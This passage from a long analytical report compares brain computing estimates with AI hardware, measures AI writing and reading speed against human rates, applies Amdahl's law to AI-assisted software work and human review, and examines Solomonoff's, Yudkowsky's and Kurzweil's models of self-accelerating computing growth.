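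The brain's energy use gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Today's multiplier circuits erase many bits for each operation, so a computer that used them could do only about 10¹⁹ operations a second on the same power, even if each erasure took the minimum energy. The limit isn't strict, because a brain could in theory do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits.

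Communication between neurons is the least developed basis for an estimate. AI Impacts counted the signals that pass through synapses each second and compared that rate with how fast supercomputers can follow links in a network. It then used the ratio of this speed to FLOP/s in eight supercomputers to estimate the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The two results differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith had not checked either.

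Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. These figures estimate how much would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. He compares the problem to studying an existing bridge to learn how many bricks a new one needs. A builder can learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether a better design would need only half as many.

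In his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith warns that the science is far from settled and that the experts he found may have leaned towards low figures. He also assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processor busy, which is generous given the memory wall.

### Running a mind and training one

A forecaster can at most use such an estimate to work out when the hardware to run a mind will be affordable. The program must also be developed, which in machine learning is done through training, and training takes far more computing than running the finished program. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

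This helps explain why so little happened when computers first matched the lower estimates. In 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. In October of that year, Bostrom noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Even at full speed, Blue Gene/L would have needed about 12 years to perform the roughly 10²³ operations used to train the language model GPT-3, and about 60,000 years to perform those used to train Grok 4.

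Moravec expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in robots, to do the learning once, after which engineers would copy the result into every robot. But he didn't include the computation needed for training when he estimated his forecast date.

Human learning seems to take much less computation than training a large AI model. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many.

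In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to add the computation needed for training to the forecast. She used the brain estimates to judge how large a neural network would have to be, then estimated how many examples it would need to learn from. That number depends on how long each task lasts, so she considered tasks lasting from seconds to years. She multiplied the network's size by the number of examples to estimate the computation for training, and averaged the results with other guesses, such as the total computation done by animal brains during evolution. Then she used trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to project when developers could afford that much computation.

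Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander. Most current forecasts are earlier. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) attributes the difference mainly to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make computing about 30% more productive each year. Later estimates of the gain are about 200%. Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years, a gain of about 70% a year. She chose a lower rate because she expected slower progress on broader abilities. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

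In Alexander's account, the model implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while the later data show 10.7-fold. The gap between GPT-3 and the target was about 12 factors of ten, which would take 22 years to close at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one. When the analyst John Crox put the newer data into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, the forecast date moved to 2030.

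The corrected forecast is also uncertain, because the rate of algorithmic progress is still disputed. With the same growth in physical computation, the 12 factors of ten would take 14 years if algorithms improved twofold each year, and about eight years if they improved tenfold. These calculations assume the target is right and don't test it.

### Does a machine have to compute like a brain?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects forecasts based on the computing power of the brain. The essay is a dialogue in which he argues with largely imagined versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a given state of knowledge requires. He argues that forecasters can plot only the first, so they can't derive the date from a brain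 estimate.

Yudkowsky's main analogy is with energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently. He also expects estimates based on the brain to overstate the computing AI needs, because chips can carry out long sequences of steps that slow neurons can't, and because the computing needed keeps falling as knowledge accumulates.

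Cotra assumes that better algorithms double the value of computing every two to three years. Yudkowsky argues that if progress were only that fast, researchers in 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computing. He finds this absurd, because the methods of 2006 couldn't train networks of more than a few layers. The more recent estimates described above support him, since they put the gain from algorithms in language models between 2012 and 2023 at a factor in the thousands.

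Carlsmith's estimates avoid part of the objection because they don't assume that computers work like brains. They are about whether a given amount of computing would be enough with the right program. But this defends only the hardware estimate, and forecasting a date also requires predicting when someone will write or train that program.

The energy analogy is also weak because twenty watts of electricity was never scarce enough to hold AI back, whereas a shortage of computing power could have, and probably did. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, AI programs had about 1 MIPS to work with from 1960 to 1990. Computers became far more powerful per dollar in those decades, but AI researchers moved from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, which offset the gains. Their computing power began to grow in the 1990s, and programs that read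 text and recognized speech soon followed. The case studies of chess, weather and language models also show ability rising with computing power. This evidence doesn't prove that the brain's estimated computing power is a threshold for AI, but it makes computing power a far better guide than wattage.

Another reply is that evolution produced intelligence blindly, so engineers with similar hardware should be able to produce it too. Yudkowsky has his imagined Moravec make this argument, and answers that if it were right, supercomputers should already match the vision and agility of spiders.

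By 2026, events had supported Cotra on one point and Yudkowsky on another. Alexander argues that progress has been as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed, and that no change of method has been large enough to make her model irrelevant. Yudkowsky was closer on the date. He had argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because existing methods would work sooner than expected or because researchers would find better ones. So far, the evidence favours the first explanation.

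### The forecasts against events

According to Yudkowsky, Moravec estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed, and bring human-level AI, by about 2010. Blue Gene/L was 26 times as fast in 2005, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010. By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate tenfold and moved the date to the 2020s. He had also begun to base the date on when machines costing about $1,000, rather than the best supercomputers, would be fast enough.

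Yudkowsky made similar forecasts. In a 1996 essay, he predicted that computers would match the brain's raw power in 2021, and in 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control.

Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts came true, the second by 2020 at the latest, when Japan's Fugaku reached about 4 × 10¹⁷. His expectations about software were less accurate. He guessed that neuroscience would reveal the brain's learning methods by about 2012, and he doubted that backpropagation, then the usual way to train neural networks, would work for large ones. Developers now use backpropagation to train the largest models.

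Epoch AI's figures for AI chips provide a check on the price forecasts. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on the average AI chip bought 1.4 quadrillion bit-operations a second, or about 90 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Moravec had predicted that $1,000 home computers would reach 100 trillion instructions a second before 2030. At the recent growth of 49% a year, the average chip would have reached his figure in spring 2026. If his $1,000 is adjusted for inflation since 1998, the average chip reached it around the start of 2025.

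The table shows what the chips for each estimate would have cost at that price.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost of the chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | $1,100 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | $11,000 |
| Kurzweil, from synapses | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $230,000 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10¹⁷ | $1.1 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | $11 million |
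| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance that more is needed | 10²¹ | $11 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry | 10²⁵ | $110 trillion |

Yudkowsky reports that Kurzweil expected computing power equal to his estimate for the brain to cost $1,000 in 2023. At a growth rate of 49% a year, it would reach that price in about 2039. The price of enough computing power to simulate the brain's individual neurons would fall to Sandberg and Bostrom's budget of $1 million around 2032, in the middle of their range.

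These costs cover only the chips, not the server, network or electricity, and assume the chips run at peak speed. An H100 costs $26,000 and can't be bought in $1,000 portions, although people can rent one for a few hours. A 16-bit multiplication also differs from one of Moravec's instructions, which could be any step of any program. He made this distinction when he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only a thousand MIPS as a general computer. An AI chip is less specialized than Deep Blue, but it reaches its top speed only on large matrices.

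The memory part of Moravec's forecast failed. He expected cheap machines of the 2020s to match the brain in storage as well as speed. At the contract price of September 2026, 100 terabytes of DRAM cost about $2.4 million. Even before the shortage, that much would have cost around $200,000. AI chips also don't keep to the ratio of one megabyte per MIPS that he thought customers would maintain.

When computing at Moravec's price arrived, AI systems could do a large share of skilled work but not all of it. METR's time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, had reached several hours, but the best people still overtook AI agents in a programming contest that lasted days. Moravec expected such unevenness, and compared computing to a flood that covers arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and finally movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. He thought it would reach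 this last group within half a century, or by about 2048, so his forecast for human abilities as a whole is not yet due.

Moravec's price forecast was right partly by luck. If the yearly doubling he saw in the 1990s had continued, $1,000 would have bought 100 million MIPS by about 2017, but ordinary processors almost stopped getting cheaper. The forecast still came out right because neural networks run well on chips that do many low-precision multiplications at once. Moravec had expected the improvement to come from new kinds of transistor based on quantum interference.

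Moravec also wrongly thought AI research had to wait for cheap machines, reasoning that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to do one person's job. Developers instead spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, because one trained model can serve many users. The most capable systems were therefore trained on far more hardware than the $1,000 machine in his forecast, and their arrival in the decade he predicted is partly a coincidence.

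Cotra's highest and lowest guesses cancelled out, leaving an average close to the most plausible one, and Alexander likewise finds it "still hard to tell" whether her model reflected good method or good luck. The same doubt applies to Moravec's record. The 2020s fit his estimate of 10¹⁴ for someone spending $1,000, but they would also fit an estimate ten times higher for someone spending $11,000, so the timing is poor evidence for any particular figure.

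## How fast AI systems work compared with people

Another way to compare brains with computers is by the speed of their parts, leaving aside the total number of operations. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, or perhaps a thousand in short bursts. The clock of Nvidia's H100 chip ticks 1.83 billion times a second, at least 1.8 million times as often. If a mind could move from neurons to chips and speed up by the same ratio, it would run more than a million times as fast. At a million times the speed, it would experience a subjective year in 31.5 seconds.

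In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Such a system need not be able to think of anything that a person couldn't eventually think of. At 10,000 times human speed, he wrote, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

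### Why a faster clock isn't a faster mind

A clock cycle and the firing of a neuron involve very different amounts of work. A neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses before it fires, and about 100 billion neurons do this in parallel. An H100 completes about 540,000 16-bit operations per cycle, or 10¹⁵ a second, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to do what a brain does. If he is right, and if someone had the right program, an H100 at peak speed would think about as fast as a person, because its faster clock would only make up for having far fewer units than the brain.

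This result is no more certain than the brain estimate behind it. If Moravec's 10¹⁴ is right, the same chip would think ten times as fast as a person, but if the brain needs 10²¹, the chip would think a million times more slowly than a person.

Adding more H100s would speed up one mind only as far as the work in each step of its thinking could be split among them. This is hard with language models because they write in tokens, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. Producing a token also means computing dozens of layers of the network in order, because each layer uses the result of the previous one. At 100 tokens a second, an H100's clock ticks 18 million times per token.

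### Ten bits a second

Human speed is easier to measure than AI speed. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected almost a century of data and concluded that people act on about ten bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Slow fingers don't explain the low rate, because people take in information about as slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one of its 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so he absorbed about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who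 learned the order of 52 cards in 12.74 seconds absorbed 18 bits a second. The actions of a professional player of the video game StarCraft amount to about ten bits a second.

The senses take in about a billion bits a second, far more than deliberate thought can handle. Zheng and Meister attribute much of this gap to the difference between parallel and serial processing. The visual system processes all parts of an image at once, while deliberate thought follows one line at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider their possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people can't think many thoughts in parallel.

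The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). According to Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), he and a colleague argue in a published comment that unconscious control of movement carries most of a person's information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that all existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and a fixed interface for each task.

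The figure also depends on how much of a message the analyst treats as predictable. Zheng and Meister estimate 13 bits a second for listening to English at 160 words a minute, but they list a study that found 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages.

These objections matter for robots, which have to walk and handle objects, but much less for office work and research, which are mostly reading, writing and deciding. But Zheng and Meister go too far when they infer that machines will excel at every human task because computing power doubles every two years. How slowly people act has no bearing on how much more capable machines become with more computing power.

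### How fast a chip can write

A language model's speed depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. To write one token, the chip has to fetch every weight the model uses for that token from memory, and then it has to fetch them again for the next. Nvidia's B200 reads 8 terabytes a second. If a model uses 50 billion weights per token and each takes up one byte, the chip reads 50 gigabytes per token, so the ceiling for one conversation is

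8,000 gigabytes per second / 50 gigabytes per token = 160 tokens per second

Faster arithmetic wouldn't raise this ceiling, so it is an example of the memory wall. On Nvidia's A100, from 2020, the same model's ceiling would have been 40 tokens a second.

Designers can raise the ceiling by having the model use only some of its weights for each token. Patel and Singh give the example of Mixtral, which has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion per token. At two bytes per weight, its ceiling on a B200 is about 310 tokens a second, compared with 86 if it used all its weights.

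Long conversations lower the maximum speed because the chip also has to read stored results for all the earlier tokens. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, these results take up 43 gigabytes after 128,000 tokens. With two-byte weights, the maximum speed on a B200 falls from 57 tokens a second at the start of the conversation to 44 at that length.

A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a model's speed in tokens can be roughly compared with a person's reading speed. Patel and Singh report that Llama 70B produces about 300 tokens a second per user on Groq's chips, roughly ten times its speed on an H100. The reading speed comes from Xie and Alanwar.

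| Person or model | Words per minute | Compared with the typist |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typist copying a text | 120 | 1 |
| Speaker giving a talk | 160 | 1.3 |
| Adult reading non-fiction | 238 | 2 |
| Llama 70B on an H100 | 1,350 | 11 |
| Ceiling for the 50-gigabyte model on a B200 | 7,200 | 60 |
| Llama 70B on Groq chips | 13,500 | 113 |

Llama 70B is smaller and older than the leading models of 2026, so its speeds are only a rough guide to theirs. Still, models clearly write tens of times as fast as people, which is far short of a million times. This ratio can overstate how much sooner they answer, because many current models write a long chain of reasoning first. A model that needs 20,000 tokens to work out a problem and writes 100 a second takes more than three minutes, and an expert might see the answer sooner.

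Models have a much larger advantage in reading. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. The limit is then how fast the chip can do arithmetic. A model that uses 50 billion weights per token does about 100 billion operations for each token it reads, and a B200 does about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At peak speed it could process a 100,000-word book in about six seconds. A person needs seven hours, about 4,000 times as long. Models can already read about as fast as Bostrom's mind with the 10,000-fold speed-up, but they can't do everything else at that speed.

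### Batching, guessing ahead and on-chip memory

Operators of AI services rarely give one conversation a chip to itself. They usually batch conversations, so the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for many of them. Suppose the 50-gigabyte model serves 50 users, and each conversation has 1.3 gigabytes of stored results. To generate one token for each user, the chip reads 50 + 50 × 1.3 = 115 gigabytes, so each user gets at most 70 tokens a second, or about 3,500 in total. A user alone on the chip would get at most 156. Batching multiplies total output by 22, which makes tokens cheaper, but it more than halves the speed of each conversation.

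Speculative decoding speeds up a single conversation. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, the way it reads a prompt. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects. If a pass yields three tokens on average, the ceiling rises from 160 to 480, before accounting for the time spent drafting. The method doesn't change the quality of the text, but it works poorly when the next words are hard to guess.

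The most expensive way to overcome limited memory bandwidth is to keep the weights in on-chip memory, as Groq and Cerebras do. Each Groq chip reads its own memory at 80 terabytes a second, ten times as fast as a B200, but holds only 230 megabytes. According to Patel and Singh, running Llama 70B takes about 576 of these chips in nine racks. Together they could read 70 gigabytes of weights more than 600,000 times a second, yet each user gets only about 300 tokens a second. Memory bandwidth is no longer the bottleneck, but each token still has to pass through the layers in order, and the results have to travel from chip to chip.

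Customers will pay for this kind of speed. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a deal worth more than $10 billion with Cerebras, partly to get faster answers from models that reason at length.

### Eleven days for half a million lines

A company can finish a job sooner by using a faster system or by running many copies of a model at once. Each copy can run all 168 hours of the week, while an office worker works about 40.

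A software project from May 2026 shows how these advantages combine. Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to port Bun, a popular program he created for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that porting the 535,496 lines would have taken a small team of engineers a year. It took 11 days with the model. He ran about 50 workflows, automated loops in which one copy of the model wrote code, at least two others looked for errors and another applied the corrections. For most of that time, Sumner read the outputs and adjusted the loops when something went wrong.

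The port was about 33 times as fast as his estimate for the team. Most of the gain could have come from the number of copies and the hours they worked. In the busiest phases 64 copies ran at once, and if they had run around the clock, they would have put in 54 times as many hours a week as five engineers. At its peak the group wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or 20 per copy. That is roughly as fast as an expert typist copies text, a speed programmers don't sustain for hours when writing code. Many of the copies were reviewing at the time, so those that wrote were faster than this average.

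The record of changes shows that the copies added nearly 800,000 lines of code on the first day, but none of it worked yet. They spent most of the remaining ten days fixing about 16,000 errors that kept the program from compiling, then getting it to pass its tests on six platforms. Some delays had nothing to do with the model's speed. Early on, copies interfered with each other's files, and the computer ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

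The project was unusually suitable for AI because the old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and a test suite with a million checks worked for both versions. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and the year he gives for human engineers is his own estimate. Some independent evidence supports the result. In July, Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests that the new version was already running on customers' machines.

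There is much less controlled evidence on elapsed time, and most of it is about people using AI, not AI working alone. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites randomized trials in which developers with AI tools finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster. In a field study of experienced open-source developers, those using AI took 19% longer. These studies used older tools than Sumner did. Time horizons don't show how fast AI works, because they measure how long a task takes a person. The programming contest described earlier did compare elapsed time, and the best people came out ahead.

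### Amdahl's law

If the copies had written their first draft of Bun in no time at all, the port would still have taken about ten days instead of 11. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general point in 1967, and others later put it into a formula. If a share p of a job runs k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job runs

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. Suppose 80% of a job runs 100 times as fast. What used to take 100 hours now takes 20 hours for the unchanged part and 0.8 hours for the rest, or 20.8 in total, so the job is only 4.8 times as fast.

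| Share of the job that speeds up | Whole job if that share runs 100 times as fast | Whole job if it runs a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times as fast | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 95% | 17 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 91 times | 999 times |

For most jobs, then, it hardly matters whether the fast part runs a hundred times or a million times as fast.

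Amdahl was writing about computers with several processors, but his law applies to any work that people or machines can partly divide, as Végh (2017) points out in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*. The formula overestimates the speedup because it assumes that dividing the work takes no time and that all the pieces take equally long. In one of Végh's examples, a job that should run twice as fast runs only 1.4 times as fast once he allows for coordination and uneven pieces.

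Experiments and factories are obvious slow parts. If a medical trial has to follow patients for a year, faster analysis can save at most the weeks the analysis used to take. If a new chip takes a year to design and another year to manufacture and test, even instant design would only halve the total time. To a mind running a million times as fast as a person, a five-minute experiment would seem to last nine and a half years. For this reason, Bostrom expected such a mind to prefer working with digital objects.

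### When people have to check the work

People also slow the work down when they review code and give instructions. Sumner's port added more than a million lines of code. At ten words per line and a normal reading speed of 238 words a minute, one person would need 700 hours to read it once, and 11 days have only 264 hours. Careful checking would take even longer. *Leverage Laws* (2026) takes human speech, at about 20 bits a second, as the limit on how fast people can instruct agents. It predicts more room for improvement in how fast agents can inform people, because people can take in a good diagram much faster than the same information in prose.

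He and colleagues studied a software company that tried to double its output with AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave the engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

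The company reached its goal only in the tenth month. To estimate AI's part in this, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and compared that with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% at first, kept growing with use, and doubled after roughly nine months. Additional working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. There was hardly any improvement in old parts of the company's code.

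Review became the bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. But the share of changes that engineers later undid or fixed stayed flat, so these measures show no detectable damage from the lighter human review.

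The company paid for AI tools without usage limits, and He and colleagues consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The number of pull requests is only a rough measure of useful work.

Other data also show people reviewing less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests written by AI agents in popular open-source projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though a maintainer may read a change without recording a review. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied 224 organizations, including many AI developers, and found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. Reviewers wrote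 fewer comments per line even on changes that showed no sign of AI.

### Can the slow parts be replaced?

Amdahl's formula describes a job whose parts stay the same, but people have more reason to reorganize a slow step once everything around it is fast. If 80% of a job runs 100 times as fast and someone then moves half of the remaining 20% into the fast part, the overall speed-up rises from 4.8 to 9.2. Moving half of what is still slow raises it to 17. A forecaster who treated today's slow share as fixed would miss these gains.

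Both software cases support the reply. Sumner relied on the tests and on copies of the model that reviewed the work, rather than trying to read a million lines. These copies saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review took over much of the checking. But reorganizing takes time too. The computers that businesses bought between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also changed how they worked and trained people in new skills, according to He and colleagues.

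Replacing human review also removes some of its benefits. Colleagues learn how a program works by reading each other's changes, and they may notice that a change works as intended but shouldn't have been made. If they stop reading changes, counts of later fixes won't show the loss of understanding until someone needs it. A company that keeps human review for these reasons has to accept a slower pace.

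Experiments are harder to speed up than review. Simulation can replace some experiments, but only where researchers already know enough to trust it. Better analysis can also reduce the number of experiments they need. More laboratories help when the experiments are independent, since a hundred laboratories can run a hundred one-year experiments in a year. But if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, ten one-year experiments take ten years, however many laboratories there are.

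## Models in which faster computers speed up their own improvement

As long as people design chips and programs, a faster computer helps them only as a better tool would. If machines did the research themselves, every gain in computing would also add research capacity. Ray Solomonoff, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil each built a simple model of this loop. Computing power becomes infinite within years in two of the models but always stays finite in the third, because they make different assumptions about how research produces faster machines.

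### Solomonoff's two equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a time when machines can do the work of computer scientists. Let c be the world's capacity for computer science research, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

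dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

In the first equation, research capacity grows with the money spent times the computing each dollar buys. In the second, doubling the size of the research community doubles the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halves the cost of computing every four years, so A is ln 2 / 4, or 0.173. When R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has.

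To solve the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = A · c · x and replace x with (dc/dt) / R. Integrating gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1) / (2R), and putting this into the first equation leaves

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1) / 2

Once c is large, its growth is roughly A · c² / 2. When c doubles, it grows four times as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. These ever-shorter doublings add up to a finite time, and near the end c follows the hyperbolic formula C / (T − t), with C = 2/A. The date T at which c becomes infinite is

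T = ∫ dc / (R + A(c² − 1) / 2), taken from c = 1 to infinity

Solomonoff printed T for three levels of spending. Direct integration gives slightly shorter times, a difference that doesn't affect his argument.

| R | Solomonoff's T | T by direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

He considered R = 0.1 a realistic case. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. By 2025, after the price had halved ten times, they would cost $100 million. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, the equations above would reach infinity in about 2036. The next table shows this case, calculated with those equations.

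| Years after the start | Research capacity | Computing per dollar | Computing per dollar with human researchers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 | 5.5 |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 | 6.6 |

Nearly half of the 11 years passes before research capacity has doubled once, and capacity reaches 100 times its starting level only six weeks before the equations make it infinite. Solomonoff's prediction of a hundredfold increase within that period therefore depends on the equations holding almost to the end.

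Solomonoff's price forecast turned out well. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the chips for 10,000 brains cost about $110 million at the end of 2025. This is partly luck, since other brain estimates would change the figure by a factor of ten or more. The model also begins only when machines can do the research. Solomonoff thought this would first require a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take between one and 50 years.

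He warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are no longer valid. He thought the weak point was the assumption that costs would keep falling exponentially. Vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits had each sustained the fall, but he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that undiscovered technologies would do the same. The equations have another weak point at the spending levels of the 2020s. With $100 billion a year instead of $10 million, they give infinity after two months, far less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

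### Doublings that add up to four years

Yudkowsky's version, from 1996, leaves out money. Computing speed doubles every two years, and the researchers are programs that run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In this version, the researchers get faster hardware only when a doubling is complete. If they instead benefit from every small gain immediately, the speed s follows d(ln s)/dt = (ln 2 / 2) · s and becomes infinite after 2 / ln 2 years, or about 2.9 years.

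The economist Robin Hanson objected at the time that computer power is not the same as being smart (Hanson, 1996, in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a mailing list). A reply in the same thread pointed out that the argument doesn't require them to be the same, because it assumes machines that already match human researchers and need only more speed from then on. This answers the objection, but it assumes that the difficult work of writing the program has already been done.

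Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, described the argument as an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario. He saw no justification for assuming that the doubling time would stay constant forever or that machines would have exactly human abilities. He also called the projection pessimistic because it ignored gains in intelligence and new technologies such as quantum computing.

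### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that each stage of technology provides better tools for building the next. In his model, the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power a dollar buys. This loop alone produces ordinary exponential growth.

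To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially on its own. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to N · V, so its percentage growth rate rises along with N. The result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The final formula he prints is wrong, because its exponent grows only with the square of time, but his equations do lead to a double exponential. So does the curve he fits to twentieth-century data:

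calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and about four months in 2100. It halves every 57 years but never reaches zero, so Kurzweil writes that growth rates will become extraordinarily large but remain finite. In the models of Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, the doubling time instead halves with every doubling.

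The difference comes from how knowledge becomes computing power. Kurzweil assumes that each unit of knowledge adds a fixed amount of power. He calls this conservative, because independent inventions usually multiply each other's effect. If each unit of knowledge instead multiplied power by a fixed factor, computing power (V) would be proportional to e^W, where W is knowledge. W would then grow at a rate proportional to e^W, and computing power would become infinite at a finite date, as in Yudkowsky's model. Neither assumption is based on measurements of how much research increases computing power.

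The fitted curve is also too high when extended to 2025. It gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000, several hundred times what the average AI chip delivered for the same money.

### Faster minds and better minds

Solomonoff and Yudkowsky describe what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, in which machines become faster or more numerous but not necessarily better at thinking. Hutter (2012), in *Can intelligence explode?*, distinguishes increases in speed or number from increases in intelligence by asking what participants and outside observers would experience.

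If a whole society ran as software, surroundings included, and its computers became twice as fast, nobody inside would notice, because clocks, bodies and thoughts would all speed up together. In Yudkowsky's model, every doubling takes two years by the researchers' own clocks, so they would experience an ordinary Moore's law that never ends. People outside would see each doubling take half as long as the one before.

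The simulated society would notice the speedup only when it had to wait for something outside, such as a new factory. Even if the simulated minds became no smarter, the speedup would matter to people outside, who would receive a century of research within weeks.

An intelligence explosion requires each generation of machines to be better than the last at designing its successor. Chalmers bases his argument on the proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, a hundredfold gain takes about 48 generations. At two years per generation, this would take almost a century. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all 48 fit into four years. The fast scenarios therefore usually need both an intelligence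 explosion and a speed explosion, or at least very short generations.

### When each improvement is harder than the last

In the models of Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, research never gets harder. In Kurzweil's it does, since each doubling of computing power takes twice as much new knowledge as the last. A more general way to include this is to relate performance to all the research done so far. If K is the total research effort to date,

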